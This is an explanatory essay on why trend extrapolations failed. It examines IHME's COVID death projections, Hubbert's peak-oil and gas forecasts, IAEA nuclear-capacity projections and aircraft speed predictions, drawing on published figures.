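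IHME's director, Christopher Murray, answered critics by saying "We were willing to make a forecast". IHME had built the model to help hospitals prepare, and a hospital manager ordering ventilators needs to know how many patients will come. Schroeder acknowledges both points. He also discloses that he was once a visiting fellow at IHME and has written with Murray, though he had no contact with anyone there during the pandemic.

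IHME did not state the condition consistently either. According to Schroeder, the early April version assumed that the remaining states would impose full restrictions within seven days. On 17 April, IHME announced that the model no longer assumed any future changes in distancing mandates. Yet the paper posted on 26 April assumed that the remaining states would impose full restrictions within 21 days.

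As with Baker's conditions on births and immigration, anyone could at least check this condition without looking at the outcome. Once it was clear that many states had not issued strict stay-at-home orders, the forecast was no longer a reason to expect 60,000 deaths.

Schroeder's defence explains much of the gap between 60,000 and 156,668, but not the curve's other errors. IHME's first model also got the next day's deaths wrong, and those did not depend on whether states would keep schools closed through May. The longer-range forecasts for Europe were also too low, including for countries with strict lockdowns. On 4 May, IHME raised its forecasts by 13 percent for Italy and 10 percent for Spain, although it had not yet applied the new model there. These increases were far smaller than the American one, which suggests that the bell curve did better where distancing was strict but still fell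 too quickly after the peak.

Schroeder uses the projection to estimate how many deaths resulted from not distancing. The United States had 107,000 deaths by the end of May, 47,000 more than projected, and he attributes the difference to weak measures if the model was accurate. The flatter peaks in Europe cast doubt on its accuracy, so weak measures may have caused fewer than 47,000 deaths by that date.

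He also argues that policymakers need conditional projections more than forecasts. A forecast of deaths in California depends on a guess about what the governor will do, so it is of little use to the governor. A single projection for the strictest policy is not much better, because it doesn't show what would happen under a milder one. In July IHME began publishing projections for several policies. On 18 September it projected 263,484 American deaths by 1 January 2021 if everyone wore masks and 445,605 if states continued to ease their restrictions, with a central projection of 378,320.

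## How a ceiling fixed in advance shaped Hubbert's oil forecasts

In 1956 M. King Hubbert, a geologist at Shell's research company in Houston, took estimates of all the oil the United States would ever produce and calculated when production would have to peak if they were right. These estimates gave him a ceiling in advance, whereas Pearl and Reed had inferred theirs from the census counts.

Hubbert could not have inferred a ceiling from the production figures. American crude oil output had grown by 7.9 percent a year from 1880 to 1930, doubling every 8.7 years, and was still rising in 1956, though more slowly. He pointed out that ten doublings multiply output about a thousandfold, and that no finite deposit can sustain such growth for long.

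### Six rectangles on graph paper

Hubbert relied on two facts about any finite resource. Production starts at zero and eventually returns to zero, and the area under the curve of yearly production equals the total ever produced. Subtracting the amount already produced from that total gives the area left under the rest of the curve.

Hubbert based the total on other geologists' estimates. L. G. Weeks of Standard Oil of New Jersey had estimated 110 billion barrels for the country's land area. Hubbert raised this to 130 billion because recovery methods had improved, and added 20 billion for offshore oil. He also tried 200 billion in case the resulting 150 billion was too low. The extra 50 billion equaled eight fields the size of the giant East Texas field.

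Hubbert's first curve assumed that the United States would produce 150 billion barrels of oil in total. Each rectangle on his graph represented 25 billion barrels (1 billion a year for 25 years), so the area under the curve had to equal six rectangles. The country had already produced 52.5 billion barrels, a little over two rectangles, which left fewer than four. Output was 2.4 billion barrels a year and growing, so the curve had to rise further, but it also had to leave room for a long decline because old fields run down slowly. Hubbert found it "almost impossible" to draw a curve that differed much from his own, which peaked in about 1965. With a total of 200 billion barrels, or eight rectangles, the peak came in about 1970.

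Adding 50 billion barrels, a third more oil, delayed the peak by only five years because most of the extra oil came after it. The higher curve peaks at about 3 billion barrels a year, so five more years before the peak use up roughly 15 billion of the extra barrels. The other 35 billion make the decline longer. A symmetric curve would put half of the extra oil, 25 billion barrels, before the peak, which would delay it by about eight years at the same rate. A logistic curve through the 1955 figures gives a delay close to eight years, with peaks in late 1964 and mid-1972.

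Hubbert's 1956 paper gives no equation for the shape of its curves, and Deming reports that Hubbert drew them by hand. Most accounts nevertheless describe them as bell curves, and *A critique of Hubbert’s model for peak oil* treats them as logistic. The forecaster Richard Duncan, in Oil & Gas Journal's *Hubbert’s graphical-heuristic method (1956)* (2005), points out that the American oil curve is asymmetric about its 1970 peak, and that the world oil and American gas curves are asymmetric too. Another geologist had told Duncan that Hubbert combined the graph with whatever geological, political and economic information he could gather.

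### Estimating the total from discoveries

The predicted peak date stayed nearly the same only across a narrow range of assumed totals. In the five years after Hubbert's talk, published estimates of the total rose to 250, 300, 400 and then 590 billion barrels. The highest, from Vincent McKelvey of the US Geological Survey, would have put the peak near 2000. Hubbert complained that the estimates had grown with hardly any new information, but he had no objective way to choose among them because he had taken his own totals from the same kind of expert judgement.

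For a 1962 National Academy of Sciences report, Hubbert used industry records to estimate the total amount of oil that would ever be produced. He calculated the amount discovered to date by adding all the oil produced so far to proved reserves, the oil in known fields that companies can recover with existing equipment. Oil & Gas Journal's *HUBBERT’S UNRELIABILITY-1* explains that production followed discoveries by 10 to 12 years, so a peak in yearly discoveries signaled a later peak in production.

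This time Hubbert did use logistic curves. He used them to date the peak of discoveries to 1957 and the peak of production to the late 1960s, and to estimate a total of 170 billion barrels for the Lower 48 (the states other than Alaska and Hawaii) and the seabed next to them. He got the same total with ten more years of data, and in 1980 he got between 162 and 165 billion.

The agreement between these estimates was misleading, because the fitted ceiling was too low even before the shale boom began. The Lower 48 had produced about 170 billion barrels by 2002 and was still adding 1.76 billion a year, according to A. J. Cavallo's *Hubbert's model* (Oil & Gas Journal, 2005).

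### The peak of 1970 and the record of 2018

American oil production peaked in 1970, the later of Hubbert's two dates. Output had been rising steeply, with almost no sign of a peak in the production figures, and the first drop, in 1971, was only about 2 percent in the Lower 48. The best argument for Hubbert's method is that he could forecast the peak by using an estimate of total recoverable oil, which the production figures alone could not provide.

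He was less accurate about the height of the peak and the decline after it. Production in 1970 was nearly 20 percent above his forecast, as the energy scholar Vaclav Smil notes in IEEE Spectrum's *Peak Oil, a Specimen Case of Apocalypic Thinking*. By 2000 it was 2.3 times the forecast. New fields in Alaska, which was not yet a state in 1956, account for part of that gap.

Deming gives output as 3.5 billion barrels in 1970, 1.8 billion in 2008 and 4.0 billion in 2018, when it passed the old record. Output rose because companies combined horizontal drilling with hydraulic fracturing, which involves pumping fluid into dense rock such as shale to crack it and release the oil. By 2019, output was more than six times the level on Hubbert's higher curve and 13 times that on the lower one. By the end of 2021, the country had produced 239 billion barrels in all, 39 billion more than his larger total.

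Output has kept rising, reaching a record of about 5 billion barrels in 2025. The U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026) forecasts a further rise to 14.3 million barrels a day in 2027.

### Gas, the world and the later peak dates

In 1956 Hubbert also expected American natural gas production to peak in about 1970. He later moved the peak to 1975 and raised his estimate of the eventual total, according to *M. King Hubbert, “Peak Oil,” and U.S. Energy Policy*. Gas production did peak soon after oil, so his timing again looked good. But the government had held the price of gas sold across state lines far below that of oil, which gave companies little reason to look for more. The price then rose nearly sixfold between 1973 and 1983, which made new supplies worth developing. By 2005 production was about twice the forecast, as Cavallo reports, and in 2025 it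 reached a record 39 trillion cubic feet, according to the EIA.

World oil was much harder to forecast in 1956. The United States had already used about 35 percent of Hubbert's lower total, but the world had used only about 7 percent of its oil and gas. With so much left, the total alone did not determine when output would peak, so Hubbert also had to assume how high the peak would be. He chose two and a half times the current rate, which put the peak in about 2000, and said that a higher peak would come sooner. World output passed his assumed maximum in 1966 but had still not peaked by 2016.

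| Hubbert's forecast | Assumed total | Forecast peak | Later output | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US crude oil, 1956 | 150 or 200 billion barrels | About 1965 or 1970 | Peak in 1970; higher record in 2018 | Hubbert; Deming |
| US natural gas, 1956 | 850 trillion cubic feet | About 1970, at 14 trillion a year | 39 trillion in 2025 | Hubbert; EIA |
| US natural gas, 1970s | 1,050 trillion cubic feet | 1975, at 18 trillion a year | 39 trillion in 2025 | *M. King Hubbert, “Peak Oil,” and U.S. Energy Policy*; EIA |
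| World oil, 1956 | 1,250 billion barrels | About 2000, at 12.5 billion a year | 35.2 billion in 2016 | Hubbert; *A critique of Hubbert’s model for peak oil* |
| World oil, 1970s | 2,000 billion barrels | About 1995, at 40 billion a year | 35.2 billion in 2016 | *M. King Hubbert, “Peak Oil,” and U.S. Energy Policy*; *A critique of Hubbert’s model for peak oil* |

The 2016 figure includes liquids from natural gas, which Hubbert left out in 1956, so comparing it with his first world forecast somewhat overstates his error. In his second forecast, he overestimated how fast output would grow. High prices after the Iranian revolution of 1979 cut world demand by about 16 percent, which left more oil for later decades.

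Other forecasters kept predicting when world oil production would peak. In April 1977 President Jimmy Carter told Americans that it could probably rise for only another six or eight years. Colin Campbell and Jean Laherrère predicted in 1998 that it would peak soon after 2000. Kenneth Deffeyes, a geologist who had worked with Hubbert at Shell, predicted that the peak would fall on Thanksgiving Day, 24 November 2005. World crude output in 2018 was nearly 14 percent higher than in 2005, according to Smil.

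### A good fit at almost any total

Cleveland and Kaufmann (1991), in *Forecasting Ultimate Oil Recovery and Its Rate of Production*, fitted a logistic curve to American oil production up to 1988. Production had been falling for 18 years by then, which should have made the ceiling easier to estimate. Cleveland and Kaufmann tried ceilings on total production from 160 to 250 billion barrels and compared the fits by R², the share of the variation in the data that a curve accounts for. R² varied only from 0.988 to 0.991 across that range.

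R² is a poor way to choose between the totals here. Production rose for a century and then fell, so any hump of about the right size and date will score close to 1. The unexplained share of the variation fell by about a quarter, from 1.2 to 0.9 percent, but that difference is weak evidence. If a curve is too high in one year, it is usually too high in the next as well, so the yearly figures contain much less independent evidence than the same number of unrelated observations would. In practice, the total could not be determined within that range.

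Changing the formula widened the range of estimates. In 1981 Wiorkowski fitted two flexible S-shaped formulas to cumulative American oil production. Both fitted equally well, but one levelled off at 235 billion barrels and the other at 445 billion.

*A critique of Hubbert’s model for peak oil* ran a similar test on world data. Dividing the slope formula of the logistic curve by y gives

slope / y = k(1 − y/L)

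Here y is all the oil produced so far and L is the total that will ever be produced. If production is logistic, plotting slope/y against y gives a straight line that reaches zero at L. Hubbert used this method in his later work. On world data up to 2016, it gives a total of about 1,740 billion barrels. Fitting the S-curve directly gives 1,922 billion and appears to match past production very well. This fit implies that world production peaked in 2001 and that only about 500 billion barrels were left in 2016, or 14 years' supply at that year's rate.

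Producers reported 1,707 billion barrels of proved reserves in 2016. Some countries' figures are doubtful, as Cavallo warns, but the total would have to be overstated more than threefold to agree with the fitted curve.

### Recoverable at what price?

In 1991 Cleveland and Kaufmann described Hubbert's models as the most accurate on record, but in *Oil Production in the Lower 48 States* (Kaufmann and Cleveland, 2001) they concluded that the accuracy of his curve was "fortuitous". Their statistical model, built from oil prices, average production costs and the output limits set by the Texas Railroad Commission, the state agency that regulated oil, accounted for most of the variation in production between 1938 and 1991.

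To keep prices up, the Texas commission held more than half of the state's production capacity idle between 1957 and 1968. Import policy also affected domestic output. In the late 1950s, oil companies could land foreign crude on the East Coast for 60 to 70 percent less than American crude cost. In March 1959 the Eisenhower administration restricted imports, and domestic output began to grow again. Cavallo argues that without those restrictions, production would have peaked in 1957, with plenty of oil still in the ground.

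Hubbert's curves leave out prices, quotas and import rules. The American Physical Society's *Pedagogical Energy Modeling* considers this omission somewhat justified before the oil embargo of 1973–74, because oil prices had been fairly steady. Even at a steady price, however, the total amount of recoverable oil depends on both geology and which oil is worth extracting at that price.

*Price-supply curve explains US production below 1970s' peaks*, in Oil & Gas Journal, gives a hypothetical example of how much recoverable oil can depend on price. From the same rock, companies can profitably produce 50 billion barrels at $2.25 a barrel, 100 billion at $3.20 and 200 billion at $12.50.

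The Permian region of Texas and New Mexico, which supplies about half of American crude, is a current example. Oil executives surveyed in March 2026 put the average price needed to cover costs at $69 a barrel in one of its two main basins and $63 in the other, according to the EIA. The American benchmark price averaged $65 in 2025 and $84 in the first eight months of 2026. The higher price made many more wells worth drilling.

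Technology also changes the total amount of recoverable oil. Hubbert wrote in 1956 that companies were recovering only about a third of the oil underground, and that his totals covered oil they could extract "by present techniques". He expected better methods to spread slowly and soften the decline without moving the peak. He was right for the next 15 years, but over several decades new methods added more oil than his larger total allowed for. Nehring (2006), in *HUBBERT’S UNRELIABILITY-2*, found that Hubbert's method had underestimated the Permian even before the shale boom.

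Hubbert's paper showed that estimates of total recoverable oil can change quickly. A few years earlier, Weeks had estimated the Middle East's total at 155 billion barrels. By 1956 the region's proved reserves alone exceeded that, and Hubbert raised the estimate to 375 billion.

Price is only a partial explanation, though. Between the 1970s and the 1980s, real oil prices tripled while production in the Lower 48 fell by 20 percent. The remaining oil was getting harder to extract with the techniques of the time, and Cleveland and Kaufmann took the fall in production as evidence that this had cancelled out the effect of higher prices.

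### Is shale a second curve?

Deming argues that record output in 2018 falsified Hubbert's theory. He also considers the theory unsound from the start, because Hubbert admitted that production could pass through "one or several maxima". If a second peak can always follow the first, a single curve cannot show when a resource will run out.

Hubbert's 1956 paper included an example of oil production peaking twice. Production in Illinois peaked in about 1910 and then fell for 25 years, because geologists had found most of the fields they could detect from the surface. In 1937 companies began searching with seismographs, which can map rock hidden under glacial debris. Output peaked again in 1940, about four times higher than before. A forecast based on a single curve drawn in 1936 would have missed most of the state's oil.

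Defenders reply that Hubbert was forecasting conventional oil, which flows to a well without extensive fracturing of the rock, and that shale oil belongs on a second curve. Resilience's *M. King Hubbert’s Lower 48 Prediction Revisited*, written before the shale boom, treats the 1970 peak and later decline as confirming Hubbert's forecast. Fix (2026), in *US Oil-and-Gas Production*, accepts that Hubbert underestimated technology and that production need not follow a bell curve, but writes that world production of conventional oil peaked in 2005, roughly as predicted. He expects a second American peak when the best shale has been drilled.

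If Fix is right, Deffeyes's date was a good forecast for conventional oil. But peak-oil forecasters had also named 2000 and 2003, so one of their dates was likely to come close. Some of them predicted economic collapse, which would have required a fall in the total supply of oil, both conventional and unconventional.

The forecast still fails when limited to the Lower 48 states. Even without the Gulf, they produced 11.3 million barrels a day in 2025, according to EIA's *U.S. crude oil production rose in 2025, setting new record* (2026). That is 4.1 billion barrels in the year, well above their 1970 peak of 3.2 billion. To defend the forecast, one would have to exclude a type of oil rather than a region.

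Hubbert's forecast covered liquid crude, which is what the shale boom produces. His separate category of "oil shale", with 1,000 billion barrels in the United States, meant rock that producers must heat to make oil. His condition about present techniques better supports the defence that the boom falls outside his forecast, because producers were not fracturing shale on a large scale in 1956. But that condition also excludes deep-water drilling and many improvements in old fields. Nobody can measure how much oil the methods of 1956 would have produced by now, so a forecast limited to them cannot be tested.

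Cavallo similarly proposes treating the total as the most easily accessible oil under given technical, political and economic conditions, rather than all the oil that companies will ever recover. This is a sensible reading of the curve, but if analysts can work out this amount only after production has peaked, they can't use it to predict the peak.

To make the defence testable, its supporters would have to define conventional oil by a property measured independently of the forecast, such as how easily fluid passes through the rock. They would also have to count that oil separately and say what result would refute them. They could claim that conventional production in the Lower 48 will never again exceed its 1970 level, but this is a weak test because hardly anyone expects it to. A stricter test is whether cumulative conventional production stays below Hubbert's 200 billion barrels. At the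 2002 rate of 1.76 billion barrels a year, the Lower 48 would have reached that total in about 2019, but a continuing decline would postpone the date, so the outcome is not obvious. Cumulative production has already passed his 1962 total of 170 billion, unless defenders also exclude deep-water wells.

If a forecaster adds a second curve, its own total and peak date need to be published before it peaks. Hubbert did this for Illinois. He estimated that the state would produce 4 billion barrels across all its production cycles and had already produced a little under half of that, so he predicted a third cycle about as large as the first two combined, and no fourth. Without a fixed total, defenders of a forecast can add a curve whenever production rises, as Pearl and Reed could with their successive logistic curves.

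Fix gives no date for the second peak but says it is imminent if drilling continues to decline. He cites a 2025 report that the EIA expected American output to peak by 2027. In October 2026 the agency still forecast growth in 2027, after disruption to Middle Eastern exports had raised its estimate of the average world oil price from $69 a barrel in 2025 to $96 in 2026. Anyone testing a predicted date for the shale peak therefore needs to know what oil price the forecaster assumed.

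## How rapid early growth misled forecasts of nuclear power and aircraft speed

Hubbert called his 1956 paper *Nuclear Energy and the Fossil Fuels* because he expected nuclear power to take over as oil and gas ran down. Many planners agreed, and when the industry grew very quickly over the next 20 years, they projected that growth much too far. Engineers and airlines made the same mistake with aircraft speed, which they expected to keep rising. Far more reactors and much faster aircraft were physically possible, but buyers did not want them.

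### Growth from two small reactors

In 1975 Goodman and Krymm reviewed the nuclear industry's first two decades for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the nuclear agency of the United Nations. Their paper, *Nuclear Power Growth and Fuel Requirements, 1975-2000*, gave the world's nuclear capacity in gigawatts at five-year intervals. One gigawatt, or 1,000 megawatts, is roughly the output of a large modern reactor. The last two columns of the table follow from their figures.

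| Year | Capacity (gigawatts) | Reactors | Average size (megawatts) | Growth per year since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1955 | 0.007 | 2 | 4 | |
| 1960 | 0.13 | 24 | 5 | 79 percent |
| 1965 | 7.1 | 66 | 108 | 123 percent |
| 1970 | 20 | 98 | 204 | 23 percent |
| 1975 | 92 | 200 | 460 | 36 percent |

The figure for 1975 was a forecast, and the world actually had 71 gigawatts of nuclear capacity that year, according to the Earth Policy Institute's *World Cumulative Installed Nuclear Electricity-Generating Capacity, 1970-2008* (2009).

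Capacity in the table grew by about 60 percent a year over the full 20 years, but by 29 percent a year from 1965. The rate depends heavily on the starting date because capacity was almost zero at first, and its early percentage growth mostly reflects a few construction projects. The two reactors of 1955 had a combined capacity of 7.4 megawatts, so adding one large reactor of the 1970s would have multiplied the total more than a hundredfold.

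Capacity grew because there were more reactors and they were larger. Between 1955 and 1975 the number of reactors and their average size each rose about a hundredfold. By 2000 the number had only roughly doubled again, to 435, and the average size had risen to about 800 megawatts. The industry could move from small prototypes to full-sized power stations only once. It was also running out of new countries to enter. The number of countries with working reactors rose from 2 to 19 in the first 20 years, but only to 30 by 2007.

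### Forecasts for the year 2000

Goodman and Krymm gave 3,600 gigawatts as the most likely nuclear capacity in 2000 and 5,300 as the maximum. In 1974, the United States Atomic Energy Commission, the government body then responsible for nuclear power, had forecast between 2,450 and 3,950 gigawatts. Actual capacity in 2000 was 350 gigawatts, according to the IAEA's *Energy, Electricity and Nuclear Power* (2007). Goodman and Krymm's most likely figure was ten times too high and exceeded the 3,165 gigawatts of all the world's power stations combined. Even the Commission's minimum was seven times too high.

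The forecasters expected growth to slow. In Goodman and Krymm's central forecast, the yearly rate falls from 23 percent in the late 1970s to 10 percent in the 1990s. But the projected total was so large by then that 10 percent growth meant adding 225 gigawatts a year. The largest yearly increase in Earth Policy Institute's figures is 31 gigawatts, in 1985.

Later forecasts for 2000 fell steadily. *Growth projections and development trends for nuclear power* (Semenov, Dastidar and colleagues, 1989) reported that the IAEA had cut its low estimate by about 300 gigawatts between 1980 and 1987 alone. The forecast for 1980 in the table comes from *Nuclear Power Development* (Krymm and Charpentier), which drew partly on an international study of nuclear fuel.

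| Date of forecast | Capacity in 2000 (gigawatts) | Lower figure divided by actual capacity | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974, Atomic Energy Commission | 2,450–3,950 | 7.0 | Goodman and Krymm |
| 1975, IAEA | 3,600–5,300 | 10.3 | Goodman and Krymm |
| 1980, IAEA | 1,030–1,650 | 2.9 | Krymm and Charpentier |
| 1985, IAEA | 502–702 | 1.4 | IAEA |
| 1990, IAEA | 404–430 | 1.2 | IAEA |
| 1995, IAEA | 367–375 | 1.05 | IAEA |

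Every range in the table lies entirely above the outcome, even the one published in 1995, only five years ahead. The IAEA describes its figures as projections of plausible developments, not forecasts. This is a fair defence of the high estimates, which assume that governments carry out nearly all their announced plans. It is a weaker defence of the low estimates, because the agency based those on reactors already under construction or firmly planned and on its experts' judgement of what else countries would build.

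### A list of obstacles and no low case

Goodman and Krymm listed the possible obstacles, including construction problems, component shortages, changing designs, licensing, the difficulty of raising money at high interest rates, and public fears about safety. Most of these did hold the industry back. They also wrote that several of the constraints could not yet be quantified, and that caution required a minimum and a maximum figure.

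But the lower figure they published was their "reference case" rather than a minimum. They built it largely from national plans and expert surveys, and for the Soviet Union they partly extrapolated the past relationship between its nuclear programme and the American one. For the maximum, they assumed that all constraints specific to nuclear power would disappear within ten years and that cost alone would decide what countries built. They did not calculate a case in which the constraints got worse, so the range extended only upwards from their best guess.

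They did consider cheaper fossil fuels, but concluded that a one-third fall from the high prices of the time would hardly change the reference case. They ended by arguing that, despite any delays and setbacks, nuclear stations would probably supply more than half of the world's electricity by 2000. Nuclear power's share was almost 17 percent in 1988 and 8.4 percent in 2025.

Their article also shows how unstable such forecasts were. In 1962, American nuclear capacity was forecast to reach 40 gigawatts by 1980. The forecast rose to 95 in 1966, 145 in 1967 and 151 in 1971, then fell to 132 in 1972 and 102 in 1974. The United States had 49.7 gigawatts at the start of 1979, according to Krymm and Charpentier, and the IAEA gives 56 for the whole of North America in 1980. The oldest forecast was therefore the closest, and the next nine years of growth made the forecasts worse.

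The 1974 forecast for 1980 was about twice the actual capacity, even though it looked only six years ahead. Power stations take so long to build that most of those due by 1980 must already have been under construction in 1974, so the forecast was wrong mainly about when they would be finished. The country reached 95 gigawatts at the end of 1988.

The American Academy of Arts and Sciences cites an official forecast that the United States would have 1,200 gigawatts of nuclear capacity in 2000, but the actual figure was 98. The government had expected the country to add almost 700 gigawatts in the 1990s, but capacity fell slightly, so delay does not explain the error.

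### Slower demand and cancelled orders

In their reference case, Goodman and Krymm forecast that nuclear power would make up close to 40 percent of the world's electricity capacity in 2000, which implies a total capacity of about 9,000 gigawatts from all sources. The actual total was 3,165 gigawatts, of which nuclear power made up 11 percent. They overestimated total capacity by a factor of 2.8 and the nuclear share by a factor of 3.6, which multiply to give the tenfold overestimate of nuclear capacity.

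The first error concerned electricity demand. Semenov and colleagues report that consumption in industrialized countries grew by about 7 percent a year until the oil crisis of the early 1970s and by about 3 percent afterwards. Over 25 years, 7 percent annual growth multiplies consumption by more than five, while 3 percent doubles it. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, models from the early 1970s also greatly overestimated American energy use in 2000 because they did not allow for later oil shocks and the efficiency measures that followed. The one forecast that came close was meant to show that the country could run on renewable energy, not to predict what it would do.

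High oil prices had seemed to favour nuclear power. Goodman and Krymm calculated that nuclear fuel would cost at most a quarter as much as oil for the same amount of electricity, and that the savings would repay the extra cost of building a reactor within three or four years. But expensive energy also led people to use less of it, which reduced the need for new power stations of any kind.

The lower nuclear share is harder to explain. Utilities worldwide ordered 52 reactors in 1974, 32 in 1975 and only 9 in 1978. Krymm and Charpentier argued that economics could not explain this collapse, since large reactors were still cheaper to run than stations burning imported oil. They blamed "human and political factors", and mentioned a finished, paid-for plant that one country would not allow to operate. But their case is incomplete. They acknowledged that construction costs had risen sharply and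 that the comparison with coal was less clear. Utilities also have little reason to order even cheap reactors when their customers need less electricity than expected. Semenov and colleagues later blamed both public concern and over-optimistic forecasts of demand.

The decline began before the best-known accidents. Orders had already fallen by more than 80 percent when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979. That accident and the much worse one at Chernobyl in 1986 added to the industry's difficulties. Between 1980 and 1985, the number of reactors under construction in North America fell from 94 to 38, but the number in operation rose by only 27, so companies must have abandoned about 30.

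Total nuclear capacity nearly tripled in the ten years after 1978, as builders finished reactors from earlier orders. A forecaster who looked only at capacity would have seen rapid growth long after utilities had stopped ordering. New AIDS cases had likewise kept rising for years after infections fell.

Even in 1975, the order figures could have raised doubts about the forecast, which required annual orders to keep growing far beyond their record level. By the end of 1974, utilities had ordered about 290 gigawatts, including a record 53 that year. Another 25 years of orders at that rate would have brought the total to about 1,600 gigawatts, less than half of the 3,600 in the reference case, even if builders had finished every reactor by 2000.

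Capacity figures understate the industry's later progress. Reactors produced 54 percent of their maximum possible output in 1980 and 81 percent in 2005, so the same plants supplied much more electricity. This improvement was still far too small to make the forecasts accurate.

### Nuclear forecasts since 2000

After two decades in which forecasts were too high, some forecasts were too low. In 2000 the International Energy Agency, which advises mostly wealthy countries, projected 323 gigawatts of nuclear capacity for 2020. World Nuclear Association's *IEA Scenarios and the Outlook for Nuclear Power* puts the actual figure, on the same basis, at 415, so the projection was 22 percent too low. An industry forecast from the same year was within 1 percent of the outcome.

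The world had 377.1 gigawatts of nuclear capacity at the end of 2025, only 8 percent more than in 2000. *IAEA's projections suggest there could be 1,000 SMRs by 2060* (Hunt, 2026) reports that the IAEA has raised its projections six years in a row and now expects between 641 and 1,045 gigawatts by 2050. That would require growth of 2 to 4 percent a year, compared with 0.3 percent since 2000. The high case assumes that countries carry out their plans to expand. The agency made a similar assumption in 1985, and capacity in 2000 reached only half of what it had projected.

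Small modular reactors, of up to 300 megawatts each, are another case of growth from almost nothing. The first few are now operating or under construction, but the IAEA projects 120 to 284 gigawatts of them by 2060, which could mean about 400 to 1,000 units. In the IAEA's 2025 low case, they made up 5 percent of new capacity up to 2050. In its low case a year later, they made up 23 percent up to 2060. The longer period may explain some of the increase, but with so few reactors in operation, the projection depends mainly on plans and judgement.

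### Aircraft speed records

Aircraft speeds also rose rapidly from a low starting point. The early figures in this table come from G. Harry Stine's *How to Think a Science Fiction Story* (1961), and most of the later ones come from Invention & Technology's *The Closing of the Aviation Frontier*. Mach 1 is the speed of sound, about 660 miles per hour at high altitude.

| Year | Aircraft | Speed |
|---|---|---|
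| 1903 | First aeroplane | 30 miles per hour |
| 1920s | Fastest aeroplanes | 200 miles per hour |
| Late 1930s | Fastest aeroplanes | 500 miles per hour |
| 1947 | X-1 rocket plane | Mach 1 |
| 1953 | Experimental rocket planes | Mach 2 |
| 1956 | X-2 rocket plane | Mach 3.2 (nearly 2,100 miles per hour) |
| 1967 | X-15 rocket plane | Mach 6.7 (4,520 miles per hour) |
| 1976 | SR-71 reconnaissance jet | 2,193 miles per hour |

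Between 1903 and 1956, the top speed of aircraft grew by about 8 percent a year, doubling roughly every nine years. At that rate, aircraft would have reached about 10,000 miles per hour by 1976. Extending a straight line through the 1903 and 1956 speeds gives about 2,900 miles per hour. This looks much better, but it is still too high for jets and too low for rocket planes. A forecaster therefore had to choose which aircraft to count as well as which formula to use. In *Forecasting maximum speed of aeroplanes*, Murthy and Staib (1984) used this series as a case study to compare eight forecasting models.

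The SR-71's record speed was only about 5 percent higher than the speed the X-2 had reached 20 years earlier, though the SR-71 could take off from a runway and cruise at more than three times the speed of sound. The X-2 and the X-15 were research craft that larger aircraft carried into the air and released.

### Infinite speed by 1982

Stine, a rocket engineer and science fiction writer, plotted the speeds of every kind of transport on one curve. It began with a person running at 10 miles per hour and a horse at 30, and continued through ships, trains and aeroplanes to rockets. The curve rose faster than exponentially, bending upwards even on a logarithmic speed scale, where exponential growth appears as a straight line. He concluded that vehicles carrying people would reach "near-infinite speeds by 1982", and added that this date might be too conservative.

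Like the 1960 formula for world population, Stine's speed curve became infinite at a finite date. He admitted he had no idea how a vehicle could reach such speeds, but took the curve as evidence that someone was about to make a major scientific breakthrough. His other curves implied that by 1981 a single person would control as much energy as the sun produces, and that anyone born after 2000 would live forever, barring accidents.

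The main problem, which he had noticed himself, was that each kind of vehicle gained speed quickly and then levelled off at its practical limit. He thought aeroplanes were already levelling off. The combined curve kept rising only because inventors had repeatedly come up with a faster kind of vehicle. The past speeds of horses, trains and aeroplanes do not show whether anything faster than a rocket is possible. Broderick (1997) makes this objection in *STINE*, describing the curve as a line joining four or five separate histories. In any case, no material object can travel faster than light. The fastest people have travelled is about 25,000 miles per hour, on return flights from the Moon.

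Stine had some reason for confidence. By his account, Air Force researchers drew a similar speed curve in 1953 and used it to predict that a vehicle would reach orbital velocity in late 1957. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957. In his essay, Stine correctly predicted that people would reach orbit in 1961. More cautious forecasters had done badly. Shortly after Sputnik, the director of a leading planetarium predicted a crewed trip to the Moon in about 2000, 31 years after the actual landing.

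The success of the 1953 forecast is limited evidence for the method. The forecast covered only four years, and engineers were already developing large rockets. The researchers had also drawn the curve to persuade the Air Force to take space flight seriously, and Stine described it only after it had come true. His 1982 forecast covered 21 years and depended on an unknown invention.

### The market for supersonic airliners

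Airlines and manufacturers made less extravagant forecasts, but they too expected speeds to keep rising. In 1967 the International Air Transport Association predicted a market for 1,250 supersonic airliners between 1972 and 1978, according to the trade magazine Flight International. The British Aircraft Corporation expected to sell at least 250 Concordes, which it was developing with a French company. The two companies delivered 14 production aircraft, all to the British and French national airlines.

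Boeing was developing a larger and faster supersonic airliner with government money. The programme's manager said the government would get its investment back by the 300th sale and make a billion dollars in profit by the 500th. Senator William Proxmire replied that if the project was such a good investment, Boeing should borrow from a bank. In March 1971 the House of Representatives voted 215 to 204 against further funding, and Boeing never finished a prototype.

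The same expectations shaped the Boeing 747, a slower airliner with about 400 seats. Joe Sutter, who led its engineering, recalled that many people at Boeing and the airlines thought it had a limited future because supersonic aircraft would take all the business. Boeing therefore designed it to carry freight as well, putting the flight deck above the main deck to make room for a cargo door in the nose. By the late 1990s the company had built 1,200 747s.

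### Heat, fuel and noise

Flying faster becomes harder for several reasons. One is heat. Air that comes to a stop against the front of an aircraft reaches a temperature of

T₀ = T · (1 + 0.2·M²)

where T is the temperature of the surrounding air in kelvins (degrees above absolute zero) and M is the Mach number. At high altitude the air is at about −57°C. At Mach 0.85, the speed of an ordinary airliner, T₀ is −25°C. At Mach 2, Concorde's speed, it is 117°C, which aluminium can withstand. At Mach 3.2 it is nearly 390°C, and aluminium is no longer strong enough.

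Lockheed built the SR-71 from titanium, and Invention & Technology describes how difficult this was. Drill bits wore out after 17 holes. Some welded panels assembled in summer fell apart because the city added more chlorine then to the water workers used to wash the metal.

Drag is another obstacle. Above the speed of sound, an aircraft creates shock waves that carry away energy, so it burns much more fuel. People on the ground hear these waves as a sonic boom. The chairman of American Airlines estimated that one supersonic flight leaving New York at midnight for California would wake ten million people, so airlines could hardly use such aircraft on many of their busiest routes.

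Each doubling of speed also saves passengers less time than the last. A flight of 3,500 miles takes 14 hours at 250 miles per hour and 7 hours at 500, a saving of 7 hours. Doubling the speed to 1,000 saves another 3.5 hours, and doubling it again saves less than 2. Meanwhile, each doubling quadruples the heating term in the formula. A faster airliner also cost more per seat, whereas for decades chip makers could offer components that were both smaller and cheaper.

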